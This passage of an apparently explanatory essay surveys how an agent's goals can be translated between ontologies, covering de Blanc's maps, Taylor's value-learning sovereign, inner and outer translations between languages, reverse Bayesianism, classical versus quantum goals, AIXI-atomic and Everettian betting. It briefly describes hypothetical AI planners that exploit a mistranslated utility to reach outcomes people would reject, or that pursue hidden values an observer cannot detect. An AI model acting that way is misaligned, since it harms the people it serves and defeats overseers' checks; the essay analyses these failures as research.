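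These distances depend on the rewards, so they are better suited to checking a translation than to finding one. If we know the old goal and have a candidate for $\phi$, we can work out which merged states are far apart and how much the agent might lose by treating them alike. De Blanc's total is less informative here, because it adds up prediction errors without regard to how much the agent cares about them.

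### Translating histories for an agent that searches them

Jessica Taylor's *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* shows how much a translation has to get right when a powerful planner uses it. A human has one ontology and an AI system has another, probably finer. The map $\phi$ takes each history in the AI's ontology to a probability distribution over histories in the human's. The AI then values each of its own histories by the average utility of its translations.

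Her example of an ontology is a vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares, each clean or dirty. The machine can move left, move right or suck up dirt, and sucking works nine times out of ten. It sees only whether its current square is clean. Utility is the number of clean squares at each step, with later steps counting slightly less. This world has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 states, so a table of probabilities linking two such models would have more than 100 million entries. A table for entire histories would be far larger. Any usable $\phi$ would have to be a compact rule, such as one that finds the dirt in the new model and counts the squares without it.

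Defining utility over histories helps with some goals. "Clean every square at least once" depends on the past as well as the present, so translating single states would lose this goal unless the states recorded which squares had been cleaned. Histories also preserve how a room became warm, if the states include the heater.

Taylor considers having the AI plan entirely in the human's ontology, which would make translation unnecessary. The AI could still find plans that the human would have missed, but it would overlook any consequences that the human's model doesn't predict. If that model predicts no effects from some nanotechnology, the AI will consider it harmless to use.

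If the AI plans with a translated utility function instead, Taylor argues, the translation has to work for nearly every history the AI can consider. Human concepts such as autonomy make this hard because they depend on values and may not correspond to anything useful for prediction, and the AI's ontology may have no equivalent for them. The AI will also search for histories with high translated utility, so if $\phi$ maps even one history that people would reject on reflection to one that looks excellent, the AI may choose a plan that leads to the rejected history. De Blanc's procedure minimises a sum over all states, which can be small even when one state in ten thousand has a badly wrong translation.

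## Statements that have no exact equivalent in the other agent's language

A map between state spaces gives every new state a definite value, even if the value is only an average. De Blanc's agent, for example, came to value the middle of its corridor about half as much as the place it used to want. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) instead allows for ambiguity. When a statement has no exact equivalent in the other agent's language, the paper uses the closest narrower statement and the closest wider one, and treats the gap between them as ambiguity.

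This approach starts from languages instead of states. A language is a set of statements, which its speaker can combine with "not", "and" and "or", together with a list of the statements the speaker is sure of. A state is any assignment of true or false to every statement that is consistent with logic and with that list. One statement implies another if the second is true in every state where the first is. For example, "the shape is a square" implies "the shape is a rectangle", so the first statement is more specific and the second is more general.

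### Dollars and yuan

Suppose a woman and a man are discussing the price of a barrel of oil, and ¥100 is worth exactly $15. She states prices only in multiples of $10, and he states them only in multiples of ¥100. His statement "between ¥400 and ¥600" means the same as her "between $60 and $90". But his "between ¥500 and ¥700" means between $75 and $105, which she can't express because neither price is a multiple of $10.

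The inner translation of a statement is the most general statement in the other language that implies the original. Here the inner translation is "between $80 and $100", because any wider range in steps of $10 would include prices he has excluded. The outer translation is the most specific statement in the other language that the original implies, which here is "between $70 and $110". The translation is exact when the inner and outer translations are the same.

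An exact translation may exist in only one direction. The walker's "rain" translates exactly into the gardener's language as "drizzle or a downpour". The gardener's "drizzle" has no exact translation into the walker's language. Its outer translation is "rain", and its inner translation is a contradiction, since nothing the walker can say about the weather guarantees drizzle.

### Preferences that become ranges

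Suppose the dollar speaker gives a probability of 0.1 to each $10 band from $50 to $150, and the yuan speaker offers her a bet that pays 100 units of utility if the price is between ¥500 and ¥700. The inner translation covers two of her bands and the outer translation covers four, so the probability of winning is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the bet is worth between 20 and 40 units to her. It is better than a sure 15 and worse than a sure 45, but her preferences don't determine whether it is better than a sure 30.

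The range represents what she thinks better than its midpoint does. She has no statement about $75 or $105, and so no belief about how the probability is spread within a band. Using the midpoint would mean splitting the two outer bands in half, which would give a probability of 0.3 and make her exactly indifferent.

Comparing ranges can also hide preferences that she does have. A bet that pays 110 on the same statement is worth between 22 and 44. This range overlaps with the first bet's, but the second bet is better whatever the probability of winning is. We have to compare the bets at each possible probability, not just by the ends of their ranges.

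The way he words an offer matters too. Bets on "between ¥400 and ¥500" and on "between ¥500 and ¥600" are each worth between 10 and 20 to her. A single bet on "between ¥400 and ¥600" is worth exactly 30, because that statement translates exactly. If she is cautious and values each bet at the bottom of its range, she will pay 20 for the two separate bets and 30 for the single one, although both offers always pay the same. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove more generally that inner translation preserves "and" but not always "or", while outer translation preserves "or" but not always "and".

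The same method turns one agent's goal into a range in the other's terms. Suppose a price between ¥500 and ¥700 is worth 1 to him and any other price is worth 0. In her language, prices from $80 to $100 are worth 1, the bands on either side could be worth anything from 0 to 1, and all other prices are worth 0. If she wants to help him, she should aim for the inner translation, $80 to $100. If he wanted to avoid those prices instead, she should stay out of the outer translation, which also includes the bands.

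### When no statement is wide enough

Oil prices briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. Suppose he knows that this can happen, but she considers "below $0" a contradiction. His statement "below ¥200" has the inner translation "below $30", which to her means anything from $0 to $30. His statement has no outer translation in her language, because none of her statements covers negative prices. Guerdjikova and colleagues represent the missing translation by a symbol, $*$, for an all-encompassing situation that may include things she has never thought of.

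If he owns an oil well and asks her to protect him against prices below ¥200, she can buy insurance that pays out between $0 and $30. This leaves him unprotected in the worst case, and she cannot describe what the policy is missing.

His statement "¥200 or more" does translate exactly, as "$30 or more". Two people can therefore agree on what a statement means but disagree on what its negation means. If they sign a contract under which she pays him when the price is at least $30 and he pays her otherwise, they understand the first condition the same way, but his "otherwise" includes negative prices and hers doesn't.

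### What makes a translation consistent

Guerdjikova and colleagues call a translation consistent if it meets three conditions. The first is known as the Galois condition. Let $\eta$ be one of her statements and $\lambda$ one of his. Write $T^-$ for inner translation from yuan into dollars and $T^+$ for outer translation from dollars into yuan. Then

$$\eta \Rightarrow T^-(\lambda) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad T^+(\eta) \Rightarrow \lambda,$$

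and the same must hold with the two languages swapped. For example, let $\lambda$ be "between ¥500 and ¥700" and $\eta$ be "between $80 and $90". Then $\eta$ implies the inner translation of $\lambda$. The outer translation of $\eta$ is "between ¥500 and ¥600", which implies $\lambda$, as required. A careless translator might render $\eta$ as "between ¥400 and ¥600", which is true whenever $\eta$ is but wider than necessary. That doesn't imply $\lambda$, so the condition fails. The condition thus prevents a translation from adding ambiguity that the languages don't force on it.

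The second condition is that the inner translation of a statement always implies the outer one. The third concerns negation:

$$T^-(\neg\lambda) = \neg T^+(\lambda) \wedge T^-(t),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", both translations now go in the same direction, and $t$ stands for everything the original speaker considers possible. If both speakers consider the same prices possible, the last term makes no difference. The inner translation of "not between ¥500 and ¥700" is then simply "not between $70 and $110". The last term matters when we translate her "below $30", which is her way of denying "$30 or more", into his language. Without it, the result would be "below ¥200", which allows negative prices that she never meant to include. With it, the result is "between ¥0 and ¥200".

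The main theorem connects these conditions to a joint state space, a single set of states in which we can interpret both speakers' statements. For the oil price, we can build one by dividing the range of prices at every multiple of $10 or $15 and adding negative prices as states that only he can describe. His "between ¥500 and ¥700" is then the set of states from $75 to $105. Its inner translation is the largest set she can describe that fits inside it, and its outer translation is the smallest that contains it.

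Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that a translation is consistent exactly when it arises in this way from some joint state space. In their proof, each joint state is a maximal consistent collection of statements from one or both languages. A state with a negative price contains only his statements. The theorem requires both languages to be complete, meaning that any set of statements, even an infinite one, has a most specific statement that they all imply and a most general statement that implies them all. It also requires "and", "or" and "not" to follow the ordinary rules of logic, which they don't always do in statements about quantum systems.

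The conditions in this theorem rule out inconsistent translations, but a translation can meet them and still be useless or wrong. Any two languages have some joint state space, since we can always put their two sets of states side by side and treat them as having nothing in common. The resulting translation is consistent but useless, because the inner translation of every statement is a contradiction and only contradictions have an outer translation. A translation based on the wrong exchange rate is also consistent, so we can't use the conditions to establish that ¥100 is worth $15.

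To translate between the two languages, we need outside information about which statements in one imply which statements in the other. Guerdjikova and colleagues show that a consistent translation corresponds to exactly one such relation. If the agents describe oil prices in different currencies, we can look up the exchange rate, but when we don't understand an agent's concepts, finding the relation is most of the work of translating.

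### The common language

Guerdjikova and colleagues call the statements that translate exactly the common language. In the oil example, these are the statements about steps of $30, or ¥200, and they are unambiguous to both speakers. The joint language can express everything that either speaker can say, so possibly neither speaker can express everything in it.

Translating a statement there and back, as de Blanc did to check his maps, tests whether it belongs to the common language if both translations are of the same kind, inner or outer. Mixing the two kinds can give the wrong answer. The inner translation of "between ¥500 and ¥700" is "between $80 and $100", and the outer translation of that is "between ¥500 and ¥700" again, even though the statement has no exact equivalent in dollars. Two outer translations widen the statement to "between ¥400 and ¥800", and two inner translations reduce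 it to a contradiction, because no ¥100 step fits between $80 and $100.

### When one agent's language grows

The dollar speaker may eventually read about negative oil prices and add them to her language. Her earlier and later selves are then like two speakers, one aware of more than the other. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for how her beliefs should change.

In their model, a state specifies the consequence that each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. If she discovers a third act instead, each original state splits in two, making eight.

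Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over the consequences she already knew about. When she discovers a new consequence, they also assume that it doesn't change her preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. It follows that her new utility function $U^*$ agrees with the old one, $U$, on all the old lotteries, and that her new probabilities $\pi^*$ satisfy

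$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')} = \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}$$

for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that she considered possible. They call this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian learning the agent rules out states and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Here she takes probability from the old states in proportion and gives it to the new ones.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get or how good the new consequence is. A traveller who values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1 keeps those values when she first hears of Dakar, but Dakar could have any value, including one below 0 or above 1.

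These two missing numbers can reverse a choice. Suppose a new drug cures 90 per cent of patients and an established one cures 80 per cent. A patient who values a cure at 1 and a failure at 0 prefers the new drug. She then learns that it can cause kidney damage, which she had never thought of. She values this at −10 and gives it a 5 per cent chance. If she keeps the old 9 to 1 ratio of cures to failures for the other 95 per cent, the new drug is now worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.355, and the established drug is still worth 0.8. She switches, although her utilities for cures and failures haven't changed.

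De Blanc would calculate the value of a new state by matching it with old ones. Karni and Vierø leave the agent to form a new preference, which seems more sensible for kidney damage, since neither "cured" nor "not cured" resembles it. But their first assumption applies only to consequences that appear in both the old model and the new one. If the diamond-making agent finds that none of its old consequences exist in quantum physics, the assumption holds trivially and preserves none of the agent's old preferences.

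### Should the old ratios stay fixed?

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you are deciding whether to go to a cinema that will show either a thriller or a comedy, in either French or German. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which matters because your French and German are poor. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect the language to be easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. It is not irrational for you to now think a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before.

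Suppose you value a thriller at 10, a comedy at 0 and an evening at home at 6. If you think the cinema is equally likely to show either genre, going is worth 5 to you, so you stay in. If you come to think the chance of a thriller is 70 per cent, going is worth 7, so you go. An observer who assumes you still think the two genres equally likely will have to explain your choice by a change in your tastes, and may conclude that you now value thrillers at 12 or more.

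Steele and Stefánsson give another example in which the agent becomes aware of a possibility she had not considered. You see your partner entering your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends.

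A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that you first became aware of the party and kept your old ratios, and then learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning that is hard to justify. This seems right about the cinema, where you only notice a distinction and think about it. They conclude that the old ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant as evidence to the comparison between the old possibilities.

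Others have relaxed the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) covers cases where an agent becomes aware of new possibilities and rules out others at the same time, and it recovers reverse Bayesianism when the agent rules nothing out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate states that the agent used to consider possible. Neither change helps with the cinema, since you didn't rule out any film.

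Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, but at a different point. He argues that we need a theory of how an agent revises the possibilities she is aware of before we can propose a rule for extending her beliefs to them. Translation comes first because we can't tell whether the ratio between two old statements has changed until we know which new statements correspond to them.

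These objections are about beliefs, but noticing a new distinction can also change the utility an agent assigns to old outcomes. The fruit picker might value the apples differently once someone points out their colours. Karni and Vierø avoid this problem because the consequences in their model never split into finer ones, but people do discover distinctions within the outcomes they care about.

### Putting a value on the unknown

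Steele and Stefánsson represent an agent's awareness by the statements she can currently consider. On this account, someone who has thought only of thrillers and comedies is certain that a given film is one or the other. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson objects that standard decision theory would then have her bet her life on that claim. Being unable to name another genre is different from believing that no other genre could exist. De Canson would add the possibility "something else" unless the person actually considers it impossible.

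The objection also applies to the dollar speaker. In the model, she is sure that the price can't be negative, so she should accept any bet that it won't be. That describes someone who has considered negative prices and dismissed them, but it poorly describes someone who has never thought about them. The symbol $*$ allows for something outside her language without giving it a probability.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "something else" when she has no idea what it might include. De Canson points out that people have beliefs about such possibilities all the time. Many scientists, for example, think that nobody has yet found the correct theory in their field. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism can therefore treat growing awareness as the division of an old possibility into smaller ones. When you learn that a film could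 be a drama, you split "something else" into "drama" and whatever remains.

An agent who maximises expected utility and assigns a probability to "something else" must also assign it a utility. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence $x$ that means "none of the above", whose utility is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if it excites her. They accept only bets that someone could settle. One can promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" only in a state where something new does turn up, because the promise would be meaningless otherwise.

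With this addition, the patient might have chosen the established drug from the start. If she had given the new drug a 5 per cent chance of some unforeseen effect and valued that effect at −10, she would have made the same calculation before anyone knew about the kidney damage. The method's weakness is that it gives one value to everything she can't imagine. Once the damage is discovered, she still has to decide how bad it is, and the value she gave to unforeseen effects doesn't determine her answer.

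An agent that expects its model to change may face stricter rational constraints than one that is taken by surprise. Stefánsson has argued that rationality strictly constrains how an agent can expect to respond to a growth in awareness that it foresees, but places hardly any constraints on the growth itself.

### An exact translation can still get the value wrong

Guerdjikova and colleagues leave beliefs and belief revision to future work, and their method applies to values only through the statements an agent uses to describe what it wants. The method chooses the closest statement by logic alone, ignoring what is at stake. If the yuan speaker will go bankrupt when the price falls below ¥500, the difference between $74 and $76 matters far more to him than the difference between $104 and $106, but the method treats both boundaries alike.

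Even an exact translation can miss what someone wants. In one example, an English speaker and a Spanish speaker both believe that every animal they are discussing is a mammal or lays eggs. Only the English speaker knows about the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. For the Spanish speaker, *mamífero* rules out laying eggs, so its exact English translation is "mammal that doesn't lay eggs".

Suppose she asks for a *mamífero* for her zoo. The translation excludes a platypus, but she never decided to exclude it, because she didn't know such an animal could exist. She might be delighted with a platypus, or she might have wanted an animal that gives birth to live young. We couldn't determine which from her request, even if we knew exactly what her words meant.

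## Classical and quantum descriptions of the same world

A finer scale of prices could express everything the dollar and yuan speakers said, because their statements followed the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Statements about quantum systems don't always follow these rules, so an agent that uses classical physics and one that uses quantum physics may have no set of states in common.

### Up along z, up along x

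Electrons have a property called spin. We can measure it by passing an electron through a suitable magnet, which deflects it either up or down relative to the magnet, never in between. Physicists call particles with two possible results spin-½. We can turn the magnet to measure spin in different directions, such as the vertical z or the horizontal x. If an electron goes up along z, it will go up again when we repeat the measurement. If we measure x instead, it is equally likely to go up or down. If we then measure z again, the electron is equally likely to go either way, regardless of the earlier z result.

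A classical agent would explain this by saying that every electron has both an x-spin and a z-spin, and that measuring one disturbs the other. Its model has four states, one for each combination. A statement is a set of these states, "and" takes the overlap of two sets, and "or" combines them. Statements that combine like this form a Boolean algebra, in which "A and (B or C)" always means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)".

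In quantum theory, the spin state is an arrow of length 1 in a two-dimensional space. "z up" is a line through the origin of this space, "z down" is the line at right angles to it, and "x up" and "x down" are the two lines halfway between. A statement is certain to be true if the arrow lies along its line. "And" still takes the overlap, but "or" takes the smallest space that contains both lines. "x up or x down" is therefore the whole plane, so it is always true, and "z up and (x up or x down)" just means "z up". But the "z up" line meets the two x lines only at the origin, which contains no arrow of length 1. "(z up and x up) or (z up and x down)" is therefore a contradiction, and the Boolean law fails.

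The classical agent could reply that this is merely an odd definition of "and", and that the electron has both values even though we can't learn them together. For a single spin-½ particle, the reply is consistent. For larger systems, a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967 rules it out, at least if each quantity has the same value whatever else we measure with it. Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a short proof, which uses nine measurements on a pair of spin-½ particles:

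$$\begin{array}{ccc} z_1 & z_2 & z_1z_2 \\ x_2 & x_1 & x_1x_2 \\ z_1x_2 & x_1z_2 & y_1y_2 \end{array}$$

Here $z_1$ is the z-spin of the first particle, and $z_1x_2$ is the product of its z-spin and the second particle's x-spin, measured as a single quantity. Every result is +1 or −1. We can measure the three entries in any row or column together without one measurement disturbing another. Quantum theory predicts that the results multiply to +1 in every row and in the first two columns, but to −1 in the last column.

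If each entry had a definite value that the measurement reveals, the product of all nine values would be +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column. This is impossible, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

One solution is to let the value of an entry depend on whether we measure it with its row or its column. Spin values have this kind of dependence in David Bohm's version of quantum theory. A classical agent could therefore keep a set of states in which everything has a value, but it would have to give up the idea that the value belongs to the particle alone.

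### One goal, four translations

Suppose a classical agent gives a utility of 1 to an electron being "x-spin up and z-spin up" and 0 to the other three combinations. If we translate this goal into quantum terms by reading it as a joint property of the electron, no quantum state has that property. Every state then gets a utility of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

Alternatively, we could read the goal as a prediction about measurements, that z will come out up and then x will. Let $P_z$ and $P_x$ be the projections onto the lines for "z up" and "x up". If the electron starts in state $\psi$, the probability of getting both results in that order is

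$$\langle\psi|P_zP_xP_z|\psi\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(z\text{ up}).$$

If we measure z first and then x, an electron that is certain to be z-up scores 1/2. One that is certain to be x-up has a 1/2 chance of passing the z measurement. That measurement destroys its definite x-spin, so it then has a 1/2 chance of passing the x measurement, and its score is 1/4. If we measure x first, the scores swap and the agent's ranking of the two states reverses.

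A fourth translation copies the classical arithmetic more closely. In the classical model, we can write "x up" and "z up" as quantities that are 1 when true and 0 when false, and the agent's utility is their product. In quantum theory the product depends on the order of the factors, so a natural compromise is to average the two orders:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_zP_x + P_xP_z).$$

This operator's highest and lowest possible average values are its eigenvalues, $(1 \pm \sqrt{2})/4$, or about 0.60 and −0.10. The spin points halfway between up-z and up-x in the state with the highest value, and the opposite way in the state with the lowest.

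| Translation | z-up | x-up | Halfway | Opposite of halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z measured, then x | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| x measured, then z | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Symmetrised operator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The utility of −0.10 is strange because nothing in the classical agent's world had a utility below 0. It arises because the symmetrised translation, like de Blanc's maps, treats each quantum state as a lottery over the four classical states, but one of the "probabilities" can be negative. The four numbers still add up to 1 and give the right probabilities for x alone and for z alone.

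No other choice of numbers would avoid this. Suppose a map gives the right probabilities for x and for z, treats a random mixture of two states as the corresponding mixture of lotteries, and never assigns negative probabilities. A z-down electron has no chance of being z-up, so the map must give "both up" a probability of 0. The same is true of an x-down electron. It follows mathematically that "both up" has a probability of 0 in every state. The same argument applies to the other three combinations, so all four probabilities would be 0, but they must add up to 1.

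The two sequential translations avoid negative numbers by replacing a goal about how the electron is with a goal about what would happen if someone measured it in a certain order. We could restore the symmetry by tossing a coin to choose the order, which gives both z-up and x-up a score of 3/8, but that is another translation. The second row of the table is the right one if the agent wanted the electron to pass a test in which a machine measures z and then x, but we can't tell from the agent's utility function whether it wanted that.

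### Why the temperature goal survives

De Blanc's example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature looks as if it should have the same trouble, but its goal has a good quantum translation. Part of the reason is that the trouble shrinks as systems get larger. Suppose we have $N$ spin-½ particles, and let $M_x$, $M_y$ and $M_z$ be their average spins in the three directions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference between multiplying $M_x$ and $M_z$ in one order and in the other is

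$$M_xM_z - M_zM_x = -\frac{2i}{N}M_y.$$

A single particle cannot have a definite x-spin and z-spin at the same time, and the resulting uncertainty is as large as the spins themselves. For a small magnet with $10^{20}$ particles, the uncertainty this forces on the average spins $M_x$ and $M_z$ is negligible, so we can treat both as having definite values at the same time. If every spin points halfway between x and z, both averages are about 0.71, with random variation of less than one part in a billion. The goal "average x-spin and average z-spin both above 0.5" can therefore be translated almost exactly, although the corresponding goal for one electron has no satisfactory translation.

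Large quantities can still be in superposition, at least in principle. Quantum theory allows a state that combines a warm room with a cold one, which differs from a room that is one or the other with some probability. To detect the difference, we would have to make the two alternatives interfere. But air molecules and light bounce off everything in the room and carry away information about its condition. This process, called decoherence, makes the interference practically impossible to detect. It also leaves many copies of the same information in the surroundings, so several people can read a thermometer and agree about it without disturbing the room.

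The translation isn't perfect at all temperatures. Suppose the agent's classical model defines the temperature of a crystal by the average energy of its atoms' vibrations. A classical vibration has an average energy of $kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. A quantum vibration with frequency $\omega$ has an average energy of

$$\frac{\hbar\omega}{2}\coth\frac{\hbar\omega}{2kT},$$

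where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. When $kT$ is ten times $\hbar\omega$, this differs from $kT$ by less than 0.1 per cent. When $kT$ is a tenth of $\hbar\omega$, it is about five times $kT$, because quantum vibrations never stop completely. An agent that kept the old definition would then think the crystal was five times as warm as it was. But this is a problem only for agents that care about very cold things.

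Decoherence also assumes a given division of the world into a system, such as the room, and its environment, as Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*. They fix the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum state changes over time, and search for divisions under which the parts behave almost classically. There may be several such divisions, so someone who translates "keep the room warm" into quantum terms needs to know which part of the quantum state is the room.

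### Can the quantum description supply its own labels?

Some physicists hope that a complete quantum description would be enough to identify the room. According to Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh, the world is fundamentally just a Hamiltonian and a state vector, an arrow that represents the state of everything. Space, objects and their properties should all emerge from these two. Cristi Stoica calls this view Hilbert space fundamentalism, after the space that contains the vector, and has argued in a series of papers that it can't work.

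The difficulty is that a bare arrow has very little structure. If nobody has told us which operators represent position or momentum, all we can extract from the state vector and the Hamiltonian is a list of possible energies and how much of the state belongs to each. These amounts never change as the state evolves. Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, turns this into a short proof. The operator $U_t$ that carries the state from time 0 to time $t$ leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged:

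$$U_t H U_t^\dagger = H, \qquad U_t|\psi(0)\rangle = |\psi(t)\rangle.$$

The descriptions at time 0 and time $t$ are therefore isomorphic. If isomorphic descriptions always describe the same reality, as the view requires, then the world today is the same as the world of the dinosaurs.

In *The prince and the pauper*, Stoica (2023) describes a man, Edward, who lets measurements on a quantum particle make his investment decisions. One result makes him rich and the other makes him poor. In the standard model of measurement, the Hamiltonian is proportional to the product of the measured quantity and the momentum of a pointer that displays the result, so a transformation that reverses the signs of both leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. The same transformation turns the state with the "rich" result into the state with the "poor" one. An agent that wants Edward to be rich therefore can't tell from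 the state vector and the Hamiltonian alone whether it has succeeded.

The model covers only the particle and the pointer, and the Hamiltonian of a world with banks and mansions might not have this symmetry. But the argument about time doesn't depend on the symmetry. If Edward is poor on Monday and rich on Friday, the two days have isomorphic descriptions with or without it.

The main technical dispute is about how the world divides into subsystems. Jordan Cotler and colleagues had earlier studied Hamiltonians that can be written so that only a few subsystems interact at a time. They proved, under an assumption they support only with numerical evidence, that almost all such Hamiltonians have essentially one division of this kind. Many readers took this to mean that the Hamiltonian determines a single division. Stoica (2021) argued in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge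 from the quantum structure* that no physically relevant structure emerging from the Hamiltonian and the state alone is unique.

In *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (2025), Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio reconcile the two results. Different divisions can have the same relation to the Hamiltonian, and Cotler and colleagues count these as one division while Stoica counts them separately. Soulas and colleagues think the first, relational way of counting is right for the foundations of physics. They also claim that a Hamiltonian and a state together can select a single division, at least in finite-dimensional spaces, if we specify enough properties that don't depend on how we label the space.

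Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that this method assumes the division it is supposed to derive. The specified properties include how entangled the subsystems are, meaning how far their states depend on each other. If these properties stay fixed, entanglement can never change, but experiments show that it does. If we make them vary with time in just the right way, or fix them at one special moment, we have chosen the division ourselves. He objects that the same method would let us claim that the electron's mass "emerges" once we have specified it. But he allows that the Hamiltonian might determine facts about the laws of physics, since those don't change.

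The ring of identical rooms had the same problem on a smaller scale. In the quantum case, the dispute matters most to a translator who has only the equations. Someone who can point to a thermometer and knows which operator represents its reading already has a label that the state vector alone doesn't provide.

### An agent that keeps its classical model

The diamond-making agent from the opening section has no quantum model to translate its goal into. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, calls this agent AIXI-atomic and describes how one might build it. The design starts from AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and further restricts it to programs that simulate universes of classical atoms. Each simulated universe includes the computer that runs the agent and a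 fixed rule for converting the simulated light that reaches its webcam into data.

Unlike ordinary AIXI, this design lets the programmers write a utility function that measures the amount of diamond in any future the agent considers, because every hypothesis has the same format. They would have to adjust the classical laws a little, since these predict, for example, that hot objects give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. But if the universe consisted of classical atoms, the agent might well fill it with diamond.

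In our universe, it ends up caring about the atoms around an imagined computer, and letting it believe in quantum physics wouldn't change this. A short formula shows why Arbital treats the two designs as equivalent. If the utility function gives every quantum universe the same value $c$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$P(\text{quantum})\,c + \sum_h P(h)\,D(a,h),$$

where $h$ ranges over the atomic universes and $D(a,h)$ is the amount of diamond in $h$ if the agent does $a$. The first term is the same for every action. Even if the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, it will choose the same actions as an agent that considers this impossible.

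AIXI-atomic would be hard to recognise from its predictions, because the imagined computer simulates quantum physics accurately and the agent therefore expects the same experimental results as a quantum physicist would. It differs from the physicist in which diamonds it cares about. An observer who checked only that it understood modern physics would have no reason to suspect this difference, and would be baffled by its lack of interest in ordinary diamonds.

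The obvious remedy is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no general formula for it. De Blanc's procedure is arguably a candidate for small finite models, but it relies on the two models having a similar structure. Writing quantum physics into the agent from the start might only postpone the problem, since physicists may yet find something more fundamental than quantum fields. The agent also cannot ask its programmers what they meant if it has defined "programmer" as a thing made of basic carbon atoms and can no longer find anything that fits that definition.

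### Caring about other branches

Even two agents who accept quantum theory may disagree about what exists. In the interpretation Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement divides the world into branches, and every possible result happens in some of them. Each branch has a weight, the square of the size of its part of the state vector. In ordinary quantum theory, this number is the probability of the result, a principle called the Born rule. But if every result happens, it isn't clear what this number is a probability of.

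In 1999, David Deutsch proposed answering this by asking how a rational agent should bet. In a simplified version of his argument, measuring a particle gives "up" in one branch and "down" in another, and the two branches have equal weight. One bet pays a prize in the "up" branch, and another pays the same prize in the "down" branch. Either bet produces one winning branch and one losing branch of equal weight. If the agent doesn't care about the labels, it should value the bets equally, just as if each result had a probability of 1/2.

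Now suppose the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the bet pays in the heavier branch. We can use another quantum measurement to split that branch into two branches of weight 1/3 without changing its prize. The agent now wins in two of three equal branches, so the bet is worth 2/3 of the prize, which is the value the Born rule gives. The argument assumes that splitting a branch makes no difference if nobody's prize changes. An agent that counted branches instead would value the bet at 1/2 before the split and 2/3 afterwards. In *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, Wallace (2007) mentions his argument that counting would be incoherent even if there were an exact number of branches.

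Howard Barnum and colleagues criticized Deutsch's proof. Wallace replied in *Everettian Rationality* that the flaw they found disappears if one assumes Everett's interpretation from the start, and he later developed a formal proof. Mandolesi checked and simplified the formal part in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015). Part II (2018) examines the concepts and axioms and concludes that the proof doesn't show that it would be rational for agents in Everett's world to follow the Born rule.

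The sequel reports a worry that the proof is circular. Wallace uses decoherence to define the branches, and decoherence lets us ignore interference between them because its weight is tiny. But we normally ignore things with tiny weights because they are improbable, and the proof was supposed to establish that they are.

In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price objects to the argument's reliance on all the results being equally real. Critics had usually seen this symmetry as the main obstacle to making sense of probability in Everett's world. Deutsch and Wallace try to turn it into an advantage, but Price thinks it remains an obstacle. If all the branches are real, an agent might care how they compare, much as a parent might care whether her children have equal shares as well as how much they have in total. Such a preference doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the situation, but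 it conflicts with the conclusion that the agent should simply maximise the weighted average.

Suppose a gambler believes in Everett's branches and wants money spread fairly evenly across them. She values a bet at 60 per cent of its average payment across all branches plus 40 per cent of its average payment in the worse-off half, with both averages weighted by branch weight. She would value a fair quantum coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = £30.

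An observer whose model contains only chances sees her turn down a fair coin toss worth £50 on average and accept £30 instead. He will naturally conclude that she is risk-averse, perhaps because each extra pound matters less to her than the last. This explanation predicts her choices about the coin but fails for some other bets. Suppose she can win £100 if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even, and she has no idea whether it is. The digit is the same in every branch, so the bet can't create inequality between them. She therefore values it at £50, while the observer expects her to sell it for £30.

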